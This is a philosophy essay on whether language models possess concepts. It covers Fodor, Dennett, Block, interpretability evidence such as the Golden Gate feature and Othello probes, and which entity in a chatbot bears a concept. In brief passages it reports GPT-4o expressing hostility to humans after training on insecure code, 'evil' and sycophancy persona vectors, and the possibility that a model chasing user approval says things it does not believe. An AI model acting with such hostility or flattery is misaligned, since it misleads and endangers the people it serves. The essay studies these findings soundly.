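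Publicity, the requirement that different thinkers can share a concept, causes more trouble for this view. Fodor thought that he and Helen Keller both had the concept TREE, but a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet exists only in that model. Margolis and Laurence answer the same problem about brains by noting that we can sort tokens in several ways. For example, "cat" and the French "chat" count as different words if we sort by spelling, but as alike if we sort by meaning. If we sort by content, a direction in Claude and a state in a person's brain could both be tokens of one concept. The direction is then something like the concept's spelling in one model, so it is slightly loose to say "this direction *is* the concept of the bridge."

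Compositionality is harder because of the way features combine. In a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, features add up, and a sum is the same in any order:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{John}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{loves}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbf{d}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{loves}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{John}}$$

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and these are different thoughts. Adding directions works well enough for "orange bridge", but adding the directions for "John", "loves" and "Mary" gives the same sum for both thoughts. A language model can keep them distinct because it has separate activations for each token, and it could also use one direction for John as lover and another for John as loved. But if those two directions had nothing in common, no single item would recur in both thoughts, and Fodor's view requires one that does.

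### Testing networks for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to test Fodor's requirements experimentally. They left out the requirement about learning, because few people doubt that networks learn. They used five image-recognition networks, three pretrained on large collections of pictures and two trained from scratch. Their images showed 18 kinds of simple figure, each with an invented name. Each kind combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge types. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

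Lovering and Pavlick trained simple classifiers to read an image's name and each of its three properties from the network's internal activity. They also used a procedure that deletes the most prominent direction carrying a given property, and then ran four tests.

1. *Grounding.* The name should depend on the right visual properties. The networks were about 98% accurate. When 99% of the training images of each kind had the same colour, the pretrained networks still got about 75% right on images that broke this link, where guessing would get 5.6%.
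2. *Types.* A property should have the same representation in new combinations. A classifier that had learned "vertical" from one kind of figure recognised such properties in unfamiliar kinds about 75% of the time, and did better after seeing more kinds.
3. *Modularity.* Deleting one property should leave the others readable. It mostly did.
4. *Causality.* Deleting the layout should make the system confuse kinds that differ only in layout. All five networks failed. The system went on naming figures far more accurately than chance, even with respect to the deleted property.

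So there was a direction for layout that the researchers could read and delete, and the naming did not depend on it.

Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The networks might represent a dax as a whole, in addition to its three properties, and use only the whole for naming. Or the deletion might have missed something, since it removed one direction and could only find information in a linear form. Deleting more directions damaged everything at once. They also checked whether the properties appear in early layers and combine in later ones. The properties did become readable before the kinds did, but the mistakes on individual images didn't match until the final layer. For the pretrained networks, the fourth test shows only what the naming part relied on, because the researchers added that part themselves. The network itself might use the layout direction for something else.

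Later work puts more weight on causality. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for the concept's instances and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben finds the evidence weak for individual units, which often respond only loosely to the supposed concept and don't play its role in predictions. This leaves open whether directions do better, and the preeclampsia experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that they sometimes do. It showed roughly what Lovering and Pavlick's fourth test requires, although only in a single case. Neither that experiment nor the one by Lovering and Pavlick covers thoughts like the one about John and Mary, in which the order of the parts matters, a limit that Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge.

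### Figdor's literalism

Fodor did not need to deny that only whole thinkers think, because on his view a feature need not think anything. Carrie Figdor does deny it. Biologists write that neurons prefer certain stimuli and that fruit flies decide between smells. In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she argues that these verbs refer to the same thing as they do when we use them of people, a view she calls literalism. As she explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, an online post about the book, the biologists' claims might all be false, but they are neither nonsense nor metaphor. Scientists now apply these words only to living things, but she thinks this is an empirical matter that progress in AI may change.

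When a reader asked Figdor whether being part of a larger thinker would disqualify something from having psychological properties, she said no. There may be limits on what parts an object can have, since a flower isn't made of smaller flowers, but she saw no reason to expect the same limits on activities. She gave rotating as an example of an activity without them.

Figdor's evidence comes from mathematical models that scientists first made for people and then applied elsewhere. One of them, the drift-diffusion model, describes a choice between two options:

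$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here $x$ is the evidence so far, $v$ is the average rate at which it builds up (the drift), and $s\,dW$ is random noise. The chooser makes a decision once $x$ reaches one of two thresholds. Harder choices have a smaller $v$, so they take longer and go wrong more often. In 2014 researchers trained fruit flies to pick the stronger of two odours, and the model also fitted the flies' choices, which changed as predicted when the odours became more alike. Figdor takes this as evidence that people and flies share a capacity to decide. She uses a model of preference to make a similar case for neurons.

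Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, replies that equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, but this doesn't show that traffic is a liquid. A model this abstract can fit two things that have little else in common. Psychologists built the drift-diffusion model on the assumption that people make decisions, so the model's success with people was not their evidence for that assumption. Drayson adds that models in which a decision-maker recalls options from memory and picks a rule for comparing them have not been successfully applied to flies, which counts against the claim that flies make decisions. Even if Figdor were right about flies and neurons, Drayson doesn't think it would follow that our psychological concepts are undergoing the radical change Figdor describes.

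Drayson's objection is a strong one against inferring a shared capacity from a shared equation, though it doesn't settle what biologists mean by "prefer". For features, a shared equation is even weaker evidence of a shared capacity, because a feature's strength is calculated as a weighted sum, and so is a student's average mark. But one can hold that features are concepts without accepting literalism.

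### How far this differs from the realizer reply

Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract senses, grants that some inner representation realizes a thinker's possession of a concept. In a passage that Margolis and Laurence quote, he argues that this representation isn't itself the concept, because there may be concepts nobody ever acquires, perhaps because the sun will destroy the Earth first, whereas there can't be mental representations that are in nobody's mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that a type of representation can exist without tokens, just as a sentence nobody ever utters can still be a sentence of English.

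The dispute between Fodor and the realizer theorist looks verbal, at least where features are concerned. *Are concepts mental representations or abstracta?* (2004) argues that the dispute over whether concepts are mental or abstract is really about what exists, because only those who take concepts to be mental believe in concept *tokens*. That difference separates Fodor from Frege, but not from a realizer theorist, who believes in the same tokens and calls them core realizers. Margolis and Laurence warn that giving each side its own word can make any dispute look verbal, so it is worth looking for a case in which Fodor and the realizer theorist disagree about more than the name.

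The two sides disagree about whether a representation that the rest of the system never uses is a concept, but they differ only over what to call it. One example is the altered Claude 3 Sonnet whose later layers ignore the bridge direction. The layout directions in Lovering and Pavlick's networks may be actual examples. A realizer theorist will say that the bridge direction no longer realizes anything. Someone who thinks that a representation with the right content is enough for a concept will say that the concept is still there, though Claude can't use it. It is harder to tell what Fodor would say. The direction keeps its relation to the bridge, so it keeps its content, but he distinguishes representations by their effects on thinking, and this one has none. Both sides agree that Claude can no longer use the direction to think about the bridge, and they expect it to write the same things.

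Fodor and realizer theorists differ more seriously about representations that the system uses badly. Suppose a model has a feature that responds reliably to preeclampsia and combines with other features, so that the model can represent that this patient has preeclampsia and that her mother had it too. But the model draws almost none of the right conclusions, and it can't identify which symptoms suggest the condition or explain why it is dangerous. On Fodor's view, the model can have the concept and know very little about preeclampsia, since he thought that a four-year-old and an adult share the concept HOUSE. A realizer theorist who defines having a concept by a role that includes drawing such conclusions would say that the model lacks the concept, because the feature doesn't play that role.

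Ordinary cases give Fodor some support. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still wonder whether the tree in his garden was an elm. A realizer theorist can reply that Putnam knew that elms are trees and could ask someone who knew more, and that a person with no such knowledge would only be repeating a word. If Fodor is right, researchers who want to show that a feature is a concept need to show that it has the right content and recurs in many of the model's thoughts. A realizer theorist would also require them to show that the model uses the feature to draw sensible conclusions.

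## The view that concept possession is a pattern in what the whole system does

On a third view, best known from Dennett's later work, a thinker has the concept of a bridge if, across the situations she might meet, she does and says what someone with that concept would. Fodor and the realizer theorist both expect something inside her to correspond to each of her concepts, but this view does not require it. A feature could then be evidence of what a model will do, but it would not be part of what it is for the model to have a concept.

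### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An engineer who takes the *physical stance* works out the effect of every current in its circuits. A programmer who takes the *design stance* predicts its moves from the code, assuming that the program works as written. An opponent who takes the *intentional stance* assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and so expects it to make the best move. During a game, only the intentional stance is practical. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance really has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way.

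On this view, a system can have a belief without any internal part that represents it. In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was true and helped people play against the program. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like that. The habit came from many rules working together. Similarly, a language model could have the concept of a toll without having a direction in its activations that represents tolls.

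This may seem to make beliefs a convenient fiction. Dennett's answer, in *Real Patterns* (1991), was that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data in less space than copying them out would take. He illustrated this with printed black and white bars, spoiled by different amounts of noise. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in a regular pattern of bars, and a random fraction $p$ of the dots have the wrong colour. Copying the picture takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Someone who knows the rule only has to record the exceptions, which takes about

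$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits. That is 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10% are, and 730 if 25% are. At 50% it is 900, so the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone. At 10% the pattern is there, although the rule is false of about ninety dots.

Attributing a concept works like the rule for the bars. Saying that Claude has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is a short way to predict many of its answers about the bridge's colour, tolls and traffic, and it remains useful even if some of those answers are wrong. Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that two observers could summarise the same behaviour with different attributions, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

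In 1969 Dennett treated persons and nervous systems as separate subjects. By 1991 he had a single test for attributing beliefs to a person, a chess program or part of a brain, which was whether the attribution picked out a predictive pattern. On this view, the personal and subpersonal levels differ mainly in what we are predicting. The test gives more support for attributing thoughts about the bridge to Claude than to its Golden Gate feature. Describing Claude as thinking about the bridge makes its behaviour much easier to predict, but describing the feature that way saves no work, because anyone who has the layer's activations can simply calculate the feature's strength.

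### Clark on systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They took inner symbols to explain this fact about minds. Millière and Buckner describe the dilemma this poses for neural networks. Either a network is not systematic in this way, or it is systematic because it implements a system of symbols, in which case it provides no alternative to the symbolic account of thought.

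Andy Clark replied in *Systematicity, Structured Representations and Cognitive Architecture* (1991) that the systematicity of thought follows from how we attribute thoughts, and is not something anyone discovered. We attribute thoughts in large groups, to make sense of everything a creature does. If a child seemed to think that the dog chased the cat, but nothing she could do would ever show her thinking that the cat chased the dog, Clark, like Evans, would conclude that we had misdescribed her. So psychologists could not have found an unsystematic thinker, and the fact that all thinkers are systematic is no evidence for symbols. Scientists still have to explain how a creature produces such varied behaviour, but many kinds of mechanism might do it. Davies started from the same condition on thought but concluded that a thinker's inner states must share the structure of her thoughts.

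Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply to Clark that reusable inner parts might be the best explanation of how some creatures meet the condition for having thoughts. Similarly, every centenarian has by definition lived for a hundred years, but why some people live that long is still a medical question. Clark has shown that the definition of a thinker doesn't require such parts, but every actual thinker could have them.

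On this view, whether a network is systematic is a question for experiments on its behaviour. Millière and Buckner report tests of transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on small artificial languages. The networks were almost perfect at using known words in new combinations within familiar structures, but they failed almost completely when a sentence needed a new structure, such as deeper nesting of phrases. Performance improved significantly after other researchers removed misleading regularities from the training data. Someone who follows Clark can say that such a network has thoughts to some extent, because its behaviour shows the pattern to some extent.

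### Blockhead

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He began by strengthening the view he wanted to refute. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaced the judge's opinion with a disposition to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, and then the disposition with a *capacity*, because an intelligent being might be paralysed or have a reason to act stupid.

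This version avoids an objection that defeats behaviourism about pain, which is that a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain and feel nothing. It is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block's counterexample is a machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. Its programmers write out in advance every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Blockhead can discuss the Golden Gate Bridge as well as anyone, but it only looks up replies its programmers wrote. Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded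 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Blockhead is Evans's phrasebook speaker with an enormously longer phrasebook. The example doesn't require every thinker to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

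A defender of the pattern view can point out that nobody could build Blockhead. If the judge types 500 words and has only ten choices for each, the table needs $10^{500}$ entries, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So no real system that converses this well is a table. This is a good reason to trust conversation as *evidence* of thought, but it doesn't answer Block, because a machine that can't be built can still be a counterexample to a claim about what thought consists in.

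Another defence is that Blockhead's words aren't its own. If a suitor recites love poetry that a friend is whispering from behind a hedge, we admire the friend. On this defence, Blockhead lacks concepts because of where its words come from, regardless of how it processes them. But where the words come from is not part of what the system is disposed to do, so the defender has added a condition beyond the pattern. That condition would also make it harder to attribute concepts to language models, which learned to write from other people's text.

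A strict follower of *Real Patterns* could simply accept that Blockhead has beliefs and concepts, since its answers fit the same compact description as a person's. A less costly answer is to concede that inner organisation matters enough to exclude a table, and to deny that it matters any further. Block's own move from dispositions to capacities makes this concession natural. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals from inputs to outputs, while in a capacity the conditionals also mention internal states:

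$$\text{disposition: } i \rightarrow o \qquad\qquad \text{capacity: } (s \wedge i) \rightarrow o$$

Here $i$ is an input, $o$ an output and $s$ an internal state, such as wanting to answer. Anyone who says that a paralysed person still has the concept of a bridge is relying on facts about her that her behaviour doesn't show.

### Starting from behaviour

Language models are not Blockheads. As Millière and Buckner point out, they memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is not in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount. A model might still rely on shortcuts that work only for questions similar to those it has seen. Philosophers disagree about whether to look for these shortcuts by testing the model more widely or by examining its internal workings.

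Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue for starting with behaviour. They criticise a method in which researchers pick out an internal state, compare it with a list of the things beliefs do, and call it a belief if it does them, because too many kinds of state would pass. For example, a lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan around it, without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent. We tell the two apart by changing the situation, because acceptance depends on what is at stake and belief depends on the evidence. A classifier trained to read "true" or "false" from a model's activations can't make this distinction.

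Friedman and Duede's second example concerns intention. While a model writes a rhyming couplet, one internal state may favour *hat* as the last word while another, for *cat*, also influences the line. Iwan Williams took such cases to show that these states lack the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also make plans with a fallback in mind, and choose a first plan that keeps the second one open. We can't tell from the two states alone whether the model is doing this.

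Proponents of this view draw support from a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues on neuroscience. Nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would work out that flight exists. A more detailed example is weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields when they meet so as not to jam each other. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey disturb only a small part of the field. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

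Friedman and Duede propose treating conversation as a language model's environment and varying it systematically. Researchers can change the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. Friedman and Duede want *severe* tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. In one experiment they cite, models said whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models read about the subject or debated it, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

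This proposal is about method, and Friedman and Duede set aside whether models have mental states. Their case against classifiers is convincing, but it mostly counts against examining a model's internal states in only one kind of situation. If belief and acceptance respond differently to changing stakes, researchers can change the stakes and record the model's internal state as well as its answer. The electric fish research supports combining the two, since researchers learned from the fish's behaviour which signals to use when they went back to the mechanism.

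In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether a model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some mixture of these. They find strong evidence of representations but leave open whether the dispositions are stable. Coding agents divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans, which looks like acting on beliefs and goals. But small changes of wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its actions as serving one aim. This instability weakens the case for belief more on Dennett's view than on Fodor's, because for Dennett there is no real belief hidden behind an erratic pattern of behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. If so, the pattern would be in how the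 model chooses what to say, and it would sometimes say things it does not believe.

### Starting from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers expects more from examining a system's internals. He contrasts Donald Davidson's project of working out someone's beliefs from behaviour alone with David Lewis's, which allows the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Chalmers places Dennett with Davidson and thinks that projects like theirs have gradually lost support. For an AI system, he proposes starting from the computational facts and relevant facts about its environment, with the aim of producing a "thought log", a running record of what the system believes, wants and supposes.

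A list of active features would not be a record of a system's beliefs or goals. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system whose goal is to kill humans and in one whose goal is not to. An interpreter therefore has reason to look for how the system combines its concepts and what attitude it takes to the resulting proposition. Chalmers does not require beliefs to be basic parts of the machinery, and allows that a network may have them without being built around them. Clark could agree with Chalmers up to this point.

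Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a language model than in a child. When a child passes a psychologist's test, we already know that her brain is much like an adult's and has the same evolutionary origin, so it is reasonable to explain her success as we would an adult's. We know nothing comparable about a language model, which has also read far more text than any child. Grzankowski allows that silicon could support intelligence, but he objects that Microsoft researchers used tests modelled on those for people and animals to credit OpenAI's GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence without this background knowledge.

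Grzankowski compares the risk to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to small, unintended movements by the people watching. The case supports his claim that very different processes can produce the same answers. But Oskar Pfungst exposed the error in 1907 by testing behaviour alone. He found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight, which is the kind of severe behavioural test Friedman and Duede want. Looking inside matters more for a language model because researchers may not know which conditions to change, and the model's internals can suggest some.

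### What the Golden Gate feature can overturn

Researchers labelled the Golden Gate feature from the text and pictures that activated it and from what the model said when they clamped it. The label therefore came from what the whole model received and produced. This suggests an argument that a feature could never count against a verdict based on behaviour, because nobody would know what the feature stood for without that behaviour.

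The history of the thermometer shows why this argument fails. People marked the scale using things they could recognise without a thermometer, such as melting ice and boiling water. They could then use the thermometer to correct mistaken impressions, such as that a deep cellar is colder in summer than in winter. Researchers can likewise use easy cases to settle a feature's label, then rely on that label in a hard case.

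Suppose Claude answers twenty questions about the bridge correctly, but researchers find that each answer comes from a separate stored phrase, with no state common to them all. They would have reason to doubt that Claude has the concept and to expect it to fail on a new question, such as whether a ship with a 75-metre mast could sail underneath. If it did fail, a defender of the pattern view would say that the failure showed Claude lacked the concept, and that the internal evidence had only been a reason to expect the failure. If Claude answered this and every further question well, the defender would still say it had the concept, and would suspect that the researchers had missed a common state. On the pattern view, then, evidence from features can overturn a verdict based on the behaviour observed so far, but not one based on everything the system would do. Nobody ever knows everything a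 system would do, so in practice features can count for a great deal. A follower of Davies would go further and deny that Claude has the concept even if its answers never failed.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello usually produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening left out of its training. Classifiers could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the internal state for a square, the network's moves changed to match. It seemed to have one consistent model of the game. According to Millière and Buckner, later work on its internals suggests that it has a collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. That finding counts against a single consistent model, but not against the network's ability to play legally.

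Internal evidence can also raise an estimate of a model's abilities. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models develop a general circuit for syllogisms, which other parts of the model can override when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. The circuit suggests that the model has the capacity, in Block's sense, to grasp the logical form, and that these other parts interfere with it. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model had no such grasp.

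Labels on internal states can also be wrong, and wider testing corrects them. Researchers trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and took their success as a sign that the model represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The classifiers had probably learned to recognise something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Friedman and Duede note that the Othello results also change considerably if researchers look for "my piece" and "your piece" instead of "black" and "white". A researcher who wants to use the Golden Gate feature against the evidence of Claude's behaviour therefore has to test the feature's label on a wider range of cases than the ones that suggested it.

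## Which thing in a language model would possess the concept

When people ask whether Claude has the concept of a bridge, they assume that Claude is one thing. The same assumption is harmless for people, who each have one body and one brain. But a company that offers a chatbot has a trained model, many computers that run it, a huge number of conversations, and a named character that users think they are talking to. Which of these, if any, is a thinker? Philosophers call this the individuation problem. The thing that has a concept is its *bearer*, which need not be a person in the sense of someone others can hold responsible.

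Suppose Ana, who is writing a novel, asks a chatbot whether a pier is a bridge. It says no, because a pier doesn't reach another shore. She asks about a tree that has fallen across a stream, and it says people can use the tree as a bridge although nobody built it. Then she asks it to play Tom, a ferryman in her novel who has never heard of bridges. When she tells Tom that people in her country walk over rivers, he asks how they keep their boots dry.

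Tom doesn't have the concept of a bridge. But whatever produced his question used the concept well enough to portray him as lacking it, so at least one other thing in this conversation is a better candidate for having it.

| Candidate | What it is in Ana's case | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The network's design and its weights | It stays the same through every conversation |
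| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | As long as that hardware runs the model |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in Ana's conversation, on any hardware | Until the conversation ends or another model takes over |
| Thread | The series of instances that take over Ana's conversation from one another | Until the conversation ends |
| Character | The assistant, or Tom | As long as the model keeps producing it |

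### The trained model and the machines that run it

If the trained model has the concept of a bridge, its weights give any machine that runs them a disposition to distinguish bridges from piers and to draw the right conclusions about them.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks what users are talking to and concludes that it isn't the model. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons for this in *Where is the Mind?* (2026): a model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it.

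The model's abstractness is an obstacle, because an ability belongs to something that can exercise it. A printed book of the model's weights, for example, couldn't tell a pier from a bridge. We can avoid this problem by attributing the concept to the model as it runs on actual machines.

A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, which limits the concepts the model could have. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that in her novel a "mournway" is a bridge that opens only for funerals, and ten messages later the chatbot uses the word correctly in a new scene. If anything acquired the concept, it was something that belongs to this conversation, because the weights are the same as before.

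Incoherence across conversations counts heavily against a model's having beliefs and desires, but much less against its having concepts. The model may write as a saboteur who wants to blow up a bridge in one conversation and as an engineer who wants to repair it in another, but both characters agree about what a bridge is. Philosophers have mostly asked which thing in a language model would have beliefs, desires, welfare or consciousness, so their conclusion that it is not the model may not apply to concepts.

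The physical instance is a concrete thing, but it doesn't correspond one-to-one with a conversation. Computers in New York may handle Ana's first question and computers in Texas her second. A single processor may also work on several people's conversations at once.

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a system *enbrained* to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm, keep the same roles from moment to moment, and are used by that system alone. Human brains are fairly enbrained. Neuroscientists dispute how specialised each region is, but Ana's visual cortex will still process her vision tomorrow, and it processes nobody else's. Current AI systems are not enbrained.

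This is a problem for the argument from levels, which assumed that the Golden Gate feature is part of some larger whole, as a fusee is part of a particular clock. The processor that computes a bridge feature for Ana may also be computing it for strangers, and a different processor may compute it for her next message. It is therefore hard to find a physical whole that both contains the feature and talks to Ana.

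Shiller suggests enbrainment may affect which mental states we can attribute to a system and what makes it the same individual over time. A functionalist can reply that a causal role stays the same whichever hardware fills it, just as the office of mayor stays the same when the mayor changes. Still, a robot with its own dedicated circuits would be an easier case than a chatbot. Shiller thinks robots that must react quickly on the spot may benefit from dedicated circuits, while globally available servers do not.

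### The conversation

One can instead start from the conversation and count whatever hardware runs it. The virtual instance is the model as it runs in Ana's conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers compares virtual instances to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, an example that the online post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes. Computers around the world implement the cart, but the shopper deals with only one.

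Some chatbots switch models mid-conversation, for instance to pass a hard question to a slower model that reasons at length. Chalmers doesn't think the switch destroys what the user was talking to, so he prefers to identify the interlocutor with a thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest exchange, as its context. Chalmers says that succession is roughly a memory relation.

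If the thread has the concept, then the same thing told Ana about the pier and the tree, even if a different model wrote the second answer. Ana would probably describe it this way. The thread can also acquire the concept of a mournway, because each instance receives the history containing Ana's definition.

Beckmann and Butlin think the thread joins things that are too loosely connected. When a model processes a token, each layer stores information that the model can use when it processes later tokens. They call these connections between tokens attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, they count 64,000 streams leading into the prediction at the 101st token, and each stream carries 128 numbers.

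Beckmann and Butlin take one of their examples from Lindsey and colleagues. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it had written any of the new line. Suppose another model takes over after the words "His hunger". It can't use the first model's stored information, so it computes its own from the transcript and may plan a different ending, such as "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession. If the same model moves to another server, it usually has to recompute the information too, but the result is almost identical, so they think the virtual instance can survive the move.

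This argument works better for plans than for concepts. The plan to end on "rabbit" exists only in the first model's activations and is lost in the switch. Skill with bridges depends on each model's weights, and both models may have it. If they do, the thread could have the concept throughout, though it would depend on a different internal state after the switch. If only the first model had this skill, the thread would lose the concept at the switch, although nothing anyone said would explain the loss.

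Chalmers avoids claiming that threads really think. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief, whether or not it has any mental states. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the size of the apartment. One could define quasi-concepts in the same way and look for what has them without first deciding whether chatbots think. Congdon objects that the definition is too easily met to tell us much, and that a state which a single prompt can invert isn't a psychological state. Concepts seem harder to invert than values. Asking a chatbot to play a villain can easily reverse its apparent values, but it will still distinguish piers from bridges.

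### Characters and role play

The assistant that Ana first talks to is itself a character. Developers train the model to write a helpful assistant's replies by default. The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan has long described chatbots this way, and in *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024) he describes a model as playing many possible characters at once.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. Suppose Ana asks the chatbot to think of a famous bridge and tries to guess it. After ten answers, it says it was thinking of the Golden Gate. If she regenerates this reply, it may name the Forth Bridge, which fits the earlier answers equally well. In that case, it hadn't settled on either bridge. The "rabbit" experiment shows that models do sometimes settle on a word before writing it, so researchers have to check case by case whether a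 model has made a choice.

A human actor who plays Tom knows what a bridge is and hides it. The model differs because it has nothing that corresponds to the actor's life off stage. For the assistant, having the concept might just mean that it is true in the story that the assistant understands bridges, as it is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes does. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out that a chatbot, unlike Frodo in Tolkien's novel, can respond to what people say to it. Even so, the assistant would have to be more than a temporary role to have a concept that Ana can rely on from one question to the next.

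### Persona vectors

Research on persona vectors gives some reason to think that certain characters are more than passing roles. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a personality trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. To find one, researchers prompt a model to display the trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract the average activations:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{displayed}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{suppressed}}$$

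Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

Beckmann and Butlin use these directions to explain a strange effect of further training. After researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to express hostility to humans in answers that had nothing to do with code. A few thousand examples of insecure code couldn't have taught it a whole worldview. The training seems to have moved the model along an "evil" direction it already had, which led it to respond in ways it was already capable of.

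In a 2026 study, Christina Lu and colleagues had three openly available models answer questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In Google's Gemma 2, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. As one long conversation led a model to talk about its own experience, its activations drifted away from the assistant's end, and it began to claim that it was conscious. When the researchers stopped the drift by keeping the activations above a threshold along this direction, the claims disappeared.

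Beckmann and Butlin use the word "persona" only for a stable profile of this kind, which a model tends to fall into and stay in. The assistant is the clearest case. They think the evidence for other personas is partial, and the evidence for the overall structure comes from a single study of fairly small models. By their definition, Tom is probably only a role the assistant plays. One study they cite found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their own internal representations of what is true. Tom would then only appear ignorant of bridges, because the assistant playing him would still know about them.

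They propose two ways in which a persona could be a thinker. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the stretch of one conversation during which a single persona is active, so a drastic shift of character replaces one mind with another. On the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in the running model that produce a persona, and the assistant is the same mind in every conversation where it appears. They count the virtual instance as a third serious candidate and don't choose among the three.

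People can remain the same person through a great change of character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his head in 1848, and we still think of him as the same man. The model-persona view has a different problem, because one mind could be learning opposite things in two conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin's own small experiments raise a further problem for the view that a mind exists only while its persona is active. While the model was processing the user's words, its position on the assistant direction hardly depended on which persona had been replying. On that view, then, the assistant that answers Ana's question about the pier didn't exist while the model was reading the question. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the persona persists because the model is ready to return to it. In support, they edited the stored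 information from one model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always said it was a ghost in the machine, and the edited model always said it was a language model. They call these results preliminary.

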